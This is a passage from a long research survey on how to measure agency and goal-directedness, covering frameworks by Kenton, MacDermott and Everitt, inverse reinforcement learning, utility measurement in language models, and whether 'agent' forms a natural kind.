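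The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by breaking the connection between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments identifies every decision and every goal correctly, given strong assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to alter how anything in the model depends on its causes and let the agents know. This is hard to arrange for a mouse, let alone a company. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, not a degree of agency.

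### How much better than chance a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to prediction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but their method produces a score. They choose a decision, such as which way a mouse goes, and a utility function for the decision's results. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it and use that behaviour as a model of the mouse. This allows for mice of every level of competence without assuming anything else about them. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the mouse's behaviour than random guessing does.

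Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. The best model predicts "towards" with a probability of 0.9 and "away" with a probability of 0.1. We score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, take the average, and subtract the score for guessing:

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

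| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score per decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the utility function predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention the alternative of giving a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. Their measure has other sensible properties. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and the score is zero if the system can't affect what the utility function is about.

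The score has a true zero, and bits from separate decisions add up, so it is a ratio scale for the amount of evidence that the system pursues the goal, but it may not be a ratio scale for agency. Going from 90 to 100 per cent adds 0.47 bits, nearly as much as going from 50 to 90 per cent, but the mathematics doesn't show that the increases in agency are nearly equal. The maximum score is also higher when there are more options. A mouse with 32 possible moves and one best move could score 5 bits, so we can't directly compare scores from different problems.

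MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid where wind can blow the agent off course towards a cliff. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. A policy that chose at random a tenth of the time and made the best move otherwise scored only 2.4. One possible reason is that the measure is based on a model in which agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these random mistakes were as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. When the goal was three squares long, the best policy's score fell to 16.8, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal.

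They also extend the measure to unknown goals by searching for the utility function that best predicts the system's behaviour. Rohin Shah has objected that any behaviour maximises something. His objection applies here if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, because every policy without randomness then gets the maximum score. They therefore consider only utility functions of other things, such as where the agent ends up, but someone still has to choose those things.

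### A thermostat, a bacterium and a lookup table

We can compare these instruments by applying them to three difficult cases. The lookup table is a long list of chess positions, each with the move a strong player would make.

| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Close to even odds | Not an agent by itself | 1 bit per decision, the maximum for two options |
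| Bacterium | Probably close to even odds | Probably not an agent by itself | Low per decision, but it adds up |
| Lookup table | Agent | Not an agent | Same score as the player |

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that always makes the better choice scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. It would still score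 1 bit after the rewiring, even though it would then always make the worse choice.

E. coli also has a short rule (change direction more often when conditions get worse) and a short goal (reach the food). A single cell adjusts its sensitivity to the background level of a chemical, but if that chemical stopped leading to food, the cell would probably keep swimming towards it. Its descendants might evolve to ignore the chemical, so a lineage could pass Kenton and colleagues' test where a single cell fails. If the cell made the better of two choices 60 per cent of the time, it would score 0.03 bits per choice on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but about 29 bits over a thousand choices. Whether it outscores the thermostat therefore depends on whether we compare single choices or totals.

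The lookup table plays exactly like the player it copies, so no method that considers only actual behaviour can tell them apart. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By contrast, a small table of 24 situations and responses is exactly what they call a device.

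Kenton and colleagues would say that the chess lookup table isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the rules of chess did. For the same reason, they don't count most trained AI policies as agents, although they do count the training process. But a much larger table could list a response to every possible history, including histories in which the rules change. Its moves would then change with the rules even though its entries stayed the same. Language models raise the same difficulty, because they can react to what they read while their parameters stay fixed.

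The instruments may disagree because they measure different things, so Regnault's test is more useful for comparing versions of the same instrument. None of the instruments passes it reliably. Orseau and colleagues' verdict on the triangle reversed when agents could switch goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in one causal model but not in another model of essentially the same situation, depending on which variables the modeller labels "mechanisms". MacDermott and colleagues also admit their own score can change with how finely one describes the outcomes, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings.

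### If agency depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this sort of dependence is unavoidable. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has each property requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call these choices together a reference frame.

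- **Boundary:** a person using a stick might include the stick or not, depending on what she is doing with it.
- **Source of action:** whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model.
- **Goal:** even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
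- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

The last point explains the trouble with the larger lookup table. Abel and colleagues don't define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest picking the one with the most predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, but people want to predict different things. Hallgren (2026) says in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* that this is why control theorists and developmental biologists model the same slime mould so differently.

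Measuring agency would still be useful if the result depended on the frame of reference. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to her seat and perhaps 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Researchers could likewise score a system's agency relative to a stated boundary, set of variables and list of goals, and compare two systems using the same choices. They could also repeat the measurement with other reasonable choices to see which conclusions hold. If a person scored higher than a rock in every reasonable frame, that ranking would be informative even though no frame is the true one.

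The analogy is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues also call the choices "arbitrary", but showing that a choice is necessary doesn't show that it is arbitrary, since some boundaries and goals are much better than others for a given purpose. MacDermott and colleagues sensibly say that their score measures the evidence that the chosen variables provide. If those variables leave out what the system cares about, a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

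### How goal-directed language models are

An agent can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

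Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities would give 17, and it actually averages 16.5. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the largest gain its abilities allow, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A clumsy model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

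Everitt and colleagues test the parts of the task separately to estimate what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. In the tower task, the model doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes, and each measurement is typically off by 10 per cent. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

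Three other tasks follow the same pattern. In one, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it must also build the towers, while the program randomly alters a fifth of its actions and sometimes inserts distracting passages from Wikipedia. The last task combines building with measuring. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs for each setting.

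Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was so small that it may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it didn't come close to using its abilities fully.

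There is some evidence that the measure has construct validity. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The order was different for raw performance. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

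However, all of these tasks involved stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure properly would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, so the results are a poor guide to newer systems. They also excluded runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, although some of those failures might have shown a lack of goal-directedness.

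The estimate of ability has the same circularity. A model that makes little effort even on the separate parts will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measurements fits that assumption, but doesn't show that the models used their full ability on the short tasks. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that stops measuring may be pursuing a different goal very well, such as finishing quickly, if it was trained to do that.

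Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add evidence from inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. It chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. They also ran a version of Regnault's test by rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, which leaves the task equally hard. These changes made no statistically significant difference.

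The model also handled an intermediate goal well, reaching the final goal every time it needed a key to open a door. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. A score based only on the final result would not have shown this, because the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs.

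Arghal and colleagues then trained separate programs, called probes, to extract the model's estimates of its own position and the goal's from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This could help separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of goal-directedness, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's own map, as with Levine's drone. However, a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. To rule that out, researchers would have to alter the internal map and see whether the model's moves change to match.

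## Measuring what an agent wants and believes

Most measures of agency start from a goal that somebody has already named, such as reaching the cheese. Working out the goal from behaviour is harder, and machine learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to whatever happens at each step, and the algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy.

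How accurately we need to infer an agent's goals depends on how we will use the result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants a robot to imitate a skilled driver needn't care whether the inferred reward was the driver's real motive. Someone who wants to know what a person or machine is trying to do does need to identify the real motive.

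An agent's goals and beliefs are probably the hardest things for a theory of agency to measure, because behaviour depends on goals, beliefs and competence all at once. If Levine's drone flies to the highway, it may be trying to deliver a pizza with a bad map, or trying to reach the highway with a good one. Richens and colleagues could infer a robot's world model from its choices because they had given it the goals. We could try to infer a robot's goals in a similar way if we already knew its world model, but usually we know neither.

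### What behaviour leaves open

A quantity is identifiable if all the data we could collect would determine it uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that reward functions often aren't identifiable, because several fit equally well even with unlimited data.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. As with the utilities in the umbrella example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if the task never ends or always takes the same number of steps.

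Potential shaping is a less obvious change that makes no difference. We give every state a number, called its potential, and whenever the agent moves, we add the new state's potential to the reward and subtract the old state's. If later rewards count for less, we discount the new state's potential by the same factor. Suppose a drone can fly from its depot to a customer either directly or through a park, and the potentials are 2 for the depot, 10 for the park and 0 for the customer.

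| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 6 | 6 + 0 − 2 = 4 |
| Depot to park | 0 | 0 + 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Park to customer | 8 | 8 + 0 − 10 = −2 |
| Whole route through the park | 8 | 6 |

The route through the park is better by 2 either way, because the potentials along a route cancel out except at its ends. But anyone who took the shaped rewards literally would think the drone likes parks and dislikes arriving at customers' houses. The drone's behaviour can reveal which route it prefers, but not how the reward is divided among the steps.

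Adding the same constant to the reward for every step can change which route is best. In the same example, if we subtract 3 from every step of the original rewards, the direct route is worth 3 and the route through the park is worth 2, so the drone should switch to the direct route.

A more serious ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. A drone that wants to deliver pizzas and a drone that wants to be near customers act alike as long as every address has a customer. We can tell them apart by ordering a pizza to an empty office and seeing whether the drone goes there.

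### Rational, anti-rational or a creature of habit

The empty office is a good test only if the drone is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent when we don't know how rational it is. They split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the policy the agent follows.

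A father who always loses to his daughter at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that watching more games can never settle which, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces exactly his moves, and three of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit are very odd.

- He is perfectly rational, and his only reward is for making whatever move he does in fact make in each position.
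- He is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and his reward is the negative of that one.
- He wants nothing, and his planner ignores rewards and produces his moves out of habit.

The same trick works on a sensible account of a chess player. If his moves fit the account that he wants to win but overlooks threats to his queen, they also fit the opposite account, in which he wants to lose but his planning pursues the reverse of what he wants.

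Choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the father's moves is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit can't be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function produces the moves. The habit account is only a few bits longer than that program, so it is about as simple as any account can be. The sensible account also has to specify which moves were mistakes and how bad they were, and the moves alone don't contain that information. Its mirror image adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible account.

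Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary. For example, people disagree about which answer to Allais's problem is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The result also depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. AIXI depends on the choice of reference machine in the same way.

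People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions because no amount of observation could establish them.

### What assumptions, environments and internals add

The most common assumption about planning is that the agent is noisily rational, which means its chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of the option's value. If a woman chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, then under this assumption tea is worth about one unit more to her, because the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. The assumption rules out the possibility that she prefers coffee but tends to choose what she values less. It also lets us work out how much more she values one option than another, which we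 couldn't learn if she always chose the best one.

It goes badly wrong when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit lights up nine times out of ten. The formula implies that he values smoking about 2.2 units more than abstaining, and watching him for another year would only make us more confident of the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard model can tolerate, and conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a very slight error in the model of planning can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. More realistic models of human bias help, but nobody expects to have a perfect one. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report serious practical difficulties with this.

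Data from many environments can show whether the drone wants to deliver pizzas or wants company, but not whether it is a rational agent with one reward or an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward. Those two agents behave identically in every environment, including the empty office.

Inspecting the agent's internals can provide evidence that behaviour can't. Finding a list of moves in the father's brain, with nothing that compared them, would support the habit account, while finding a search through possible continuations would count against it. But suppose a machine calculates a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number. We could still call the number "badness" and say that the machine always picks the worst option. To reject that description we need a principle, such as that an agent tends to bring about what it prefers. A theory of agency can reasonably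 supply one, but its proponents should say that they are assuming it.

### Utilities measured in language models

Researchers can ask language models what they prefer. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and in both orders, so that they could estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

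They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

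Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the tea drinker's, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were made by coin toss. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

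Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't apply here, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance, and a single list of utilities could easily have failed to predict the model's choices. They also trained probes to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

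In their most criticized finding, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They had asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country.

### How much the answers depend on the question

A forced choice can't show that a model has no preference. When models were unsure, some kept answering "A" or kept answering "B" whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and counting such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit better. But a model with incomplete preferences, like the collector's, might also answer that way. Adding a small bonus to one option would help distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, since the bonus should reliably settle the choice only if the model is indifferent.

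In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but answered "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. They conclude that the preferences largely result from the question's format.

That may be too strong. A manager who says in a survey that nationality doesn't matter may still hire unfairly, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked directly. The experiment shows that the two formats give different results, but not which one better predicts what the model would do when lives are at stake.

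Other changes in format also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, which is the standard deviation of countries' average answers.

Rewording a prompt often affects a model's answers less than reordering the options. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), most results didn't change at all when the prompts were paraphrased, but all six models chose substantially different options when the order changed. The effect of rewording also depends on the type of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of each task and found that the standard deviation was 9.3 per cent of the mean for scores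 on a values questionnaire, but 2.5 per cent for decisions in concrete scenarios.

A model's ranking of outcomes can stay stable across languages even when the amounts it assigns to them change, and an exchange rate between lives depends on those amounts. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across seven languages. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which asked models how much money they would accept to put up with an inconvenience, found that changing the language could raise the price up to a hundredfold. A Llama model that had accepted 1 to 10 euros refused anything under 1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. The two studies tested different models and tasks, but both results could hold even for a single model, because multiplying every price by 100 leaves the correlations unchanged.

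An agent can have a good reason to change its answer, so not every change should count as instability. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium version of a product about three and a half times as often when the purchase was a special treat as when it was a normal one. That is sensible, since what one should buy depends partly on what it is for. They also chose it 36 per cent more often when paying with a gift card than with a checking account, which is harder to justify because the money is worth the same.

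### One ordering or several

Researchers usually treat a model's inconsistent answers as random noise around a single set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open models. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and isotope half-lives.

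If the same kind of noise affects every item, and a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, then it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models broke this rule on every task by more than chance would explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

This refutes the formula in *Utility Engineering* less directly than it might seem, because the formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Take the two outcomes with averages of 2 and 1, and add a third with an average of 0 and a variance of 24.5. The formula then predicts that the first beats the second 84 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 58 per cent of the time, and the first beats the third only 66 per cent of the time. But the formula can't produce a cycle of preferences, and Chawla and colleagues found some. GPT-OSS-20B chose to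 sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model contains several consistent orderings and uses one at a time. Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. In most cases, a mixture of this kind was at least as good as a single ordering at predicting comparisons left out of the fit.

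Gemma 4 31B is an exception, since one ordering was enough to describe its moral choices in the mixture model. It still broke the rule about noise, so a mixture can't be the whole explanation. In the factual tasks, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in some of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. That inconsistency is about a fact, so it isn't evidence that the model has several sets of values. The same statistical pattern can come from conflicting values or from confused beliefs, and choices alone may not show which.

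Transitive preferences aren't enough to establish a stable utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between gambles rarely showed cyclic preferences. But adding an option that was clearly worse than another often changed the odds of choosing one original option over another, which shouldn't happen if each option has a fixed utility plus the usual random noise.

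### Whether the preferences do anything

An agent's answers might be perfectly consistent and still affect only its further answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of their held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

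Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred the work done for the highly ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also responded to the stakes, since their work beat work done without any sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time when winning would fund something harmful.

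This is strong evidence against the claim that the measured utilities act as incentives for good work, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. A doctor may prefer one charity to another and still treat her patients equally well whichever charity receives her fee. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, though the effects on performance were mixed or absent.

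*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the connection in games. The researchers fitted preferences and decision errors to models' answers, then used them to predict the last round of each game. The last round requires no planning ahead, so a failed prediction can't be due to a wrong guess about how far ahead the model plans. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves.

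### Testing a claim about a goal

If an AI purchasing assistant nearly always orders the cheapest suitable item, it might want to keep costs down, it might want its manager's approval, or it might always order whatever the catalogue lists first. Anyone who claims that it wants to keep costs down should write down the other explanations and what each predicts before running any tests. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such experiments in advance, because a researcher who can choose the format afterwards can often get the answer she wants.

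1. **Compare choices, statements and internals.** The assistant's orders should agree with what it says it is trying to do, and researchers should be able to find something inside it that tracks cost and affects its orders. A disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, but it does mean that nobody should rely on just one of them.
2. **Change the question without changing its meaning.** Reorder the catalogue, paraphrase the request, translate it, and allow answers such as "equal" or "it depends". *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports these neutral answers separately instead of forcing them into a ranking, which is a good practice. If the assistant orders a different item whenever the catalogue changes, the habit account is probably right.
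3. **Predict choices in new settings.** Held-out questions in the original format are too easy a test, as Zhou and Ackerman's results show. The best settings are ones where the rivals disagree. For example, the manager might praise expensive purchases, so that an assistant seeking approval would start to spend more. The forecast should also beat a simple alternative, such as "it will do what it did last time".
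4. **Intervene on the supposed goal.** Researchers might retrain the assistant to care about delivery times, or alter whatever inside it seems to represent the importance of cost, and forecast which orders will change and which won't.

Mazeika and colleagues tried a version of the last step by retraining a small Llama model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. The new preferences carried over to questions the model hadn't seen, but those questions were also forced choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's other behavior would change.

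An intervention on a goal should also leave beliefs unchanged. After the change, the purchasing assistant should still be able to identify the cheapest item, even if it no longer orders it. If it gets the prices wrong, the researchers have changed what it believes, and its new orders are poor evidence about what it wanted. They can also change a belief instead of a goal, as with the drone's map, by giving the original assistant a false price list. If it wants to save money, it should order whatever the list wrongly shows as cheapest.

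## Checking whether the theory sorts systems into useful kinds

A classification of agents supports the theory behind it only if knowing a system's class lets us infer something that isn't part of the class's definition. Suppose "agent" means anything that adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal. Then all agents adjust their behaviour by definition, so observing that they do doesn't support the theory. But if nearly all of them also turned out to learn from failure, we could expect the same of agents we haven't studied yet.

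### Linnaeus and Mendeleev

From 1735, the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus sorted flowering plants mainly by their stamens, the parts that make pollen. Potatoes and carrots have five each, so he put both in the same class. This made plants easy to look up, but you can't infer from the poisonous leaves of potatoes that carrot leaves are poisonous too. Some of his other groups, such as mammals, were more informative. An unfamiliar animal that feeds its young on milk almost certainly has three tiny bones in each middle ear, even though Linnaeus didn't use those bones to define mammals. But he couldn't explain why such properties go together.

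The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour in 1869, and left gaps where no known element fitted. In 1871 he described the element he expected to fill the gap below aluminium, and called it eka-aluminium. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the element in 1875 and named it gallium.

| | Forecast for eka-aluminium | Gallium as measured |
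|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (g/cm³) | about 6 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | low | 29.8 °C |
| Oxide | two atoms of metal to three of oxygen | the same |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | about 5.5 | 5.9 |

A classification can make good predictions before anyone understands the mechanism behind it. When Lecoq de Boisbaudran first measured gallium's density as 4.7, Mendeleev, who had predicted a higher value from his periodic table, suggested that he purify his sample and try again. The new figure was 5.9. Mendeleev didn't know about electrons, which explain why the columns of his table work. But his table had no place for argon and the other noble gases, and he later predicted elements lighter than hydrogen that don't exist. Anyone judging a theory of agency by its predictions should count the failures too.

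### Natural kinds

Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for classes that support this sort of inference. Richard Boyd described many of them as clusters of properties that some mechanism holds together. Lions tend to share a body plan, a diet and a way of hunting because they share ancestors and breed with one another. No single property is essential, so a lion with three legs is still a lion.

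Things that look alike and share a name can differ in other properties. Jade looks like one kind of stone but is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who had measured only jadeite would expect all jade to have a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, but nephrite's is closer to 3.0. The word "agent" may also cover more than one kind of system, in which case findings about one kind might not hold for the others.

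Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* treats agents as a cluster of systems that share properties such as learning and planning. Boyd's account also requires a mechanism that explains why systems that plan also tend to learn. Competition might be one, since a planner that never learns will do badly when conditions change. But engineers can build a system with one ability and not the other, so the two might occur together in animals but not in machines.

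There is also some evidence that people are more likely to call a system an "agent" when they understand it less. A commenter on *A taxonomy of agents*, a post asking for advice on comparing how different fields use the word, pointed out that people called web crawlers "software agents" twenty years ago. The term mostly fell out of use, perhaps because so many people learned to code. That could happen without any change in how crawlers work, so a theory should classify a crawler and a modern AI agent by what they do, regardless of how familiar they are.

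### Hallgren's six fields

Hallgren proposes that researchers ask which models of agents work for which purposes, instead of looking for a property that all agents share. He builds on the intentional stance and treats calling something an agent as choosing a compression, a short description that still predicts well. For example, a list of every turn a taxi made last week would be very long, but "it takes each passenger to the address she gives" is short and, with a map, predicts most of the turns. The best compression minimizes the combined length of the description and the list of exceptions. Different fields want to predict different things, so they choose different compressions.

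His survey covers behavioural economics, evolutionary theory, developmental biology, AI and robotics, control theory, and cognitive science.

| Feature of the model | Fields that treat it as necessary |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | All six |
| Limited computing power | All six |
| Learning or adaptation | All except control theory |
| Memory | All except evolutionary theory and control theory |
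| Feedback control | All except behavioural economics and evolutionary theory |
| Strategic reasoning | Behavioural economics, AI and robotics, cognitive science |
| Collective behaviour | Evolutionary theory, AI and robotics |
| Modelling other minds | Cognitive science |

These entries aren't reliable enough to count as findings. *A taxonomy of agents* presents a shorter version of the table, based on 10 to 15 papers per field, and says that its validity is uncertain. Hallgren himself contradicts one column when he says that many robots manage without strategic reasoning or memory. Another commenter on the post observed that "memory" also means different things in different fields: it is a state variable in control theory, may be the genome in biology, and divides into several systems in cognitive science. We therefore can't infer much about a system from the fact that its field requires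 "memory".

Hallgren also suggests that some features imply others, which is more like what Mendeleev did. One of his rules is that anything with memory is goal-directed. He defines memory as keeping an internal state over time, so a hard disk is a counterexample.

A better rule is that a system needs memory to act optimally when it can't currently observe everything relevant to its choice. E. coli is too small to compare the food at its two ends reliably, so the rule implies that it must keep some record of the recent past to swim towards food efficiently. It does this through chemical changes to its sensors that last a few seconds. Biologists already knew this, but it is the right sort of inference because it uses the bacterium's situation to infer something about what is inside it. However, the rule comes from the mathematics of decision-making and would hold whatever researchers in the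 six fields believed.

### Four descriptions of a slime mould

Hallgren's main example is *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould made of one large cell. In a maze with food in several places, it spreads down every path, withdraws from the unsuccessful ones and ends up as a tube along the shortest route between the food sources. Hallgren gives four descriptions of it.

- **Control theory:** it is a minimal agent, a network of feedback loops. It should settle quickly on the best route and shouldn't learn from one trial to the next.
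- **Cognitive science:** it isn't an agent. It should react only to the chemicals around it now, and should learn nothing from experience.
- **Developmental biology:** it is an agent whose parts make decisions together. It should adapt to new disturbances in ways that simple feedback can't.
- **Computer science:** it carries out an optimisation procedure without being an agent. The time it takes should grow roughly as n² log n, where n is the number of nodes in the network.

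We can check the first prediction against the equation that Hallgren gives for it. Let ρᵢ be the density of the slime mould in segment i of the maze, and let ρᵢ* be a set point that depends on the food there. The density changes at the rate

α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ),

where the sum covers the neighbouring segments. The first term pulls each segment towards its set point, and the second evens out differences between neighbours.

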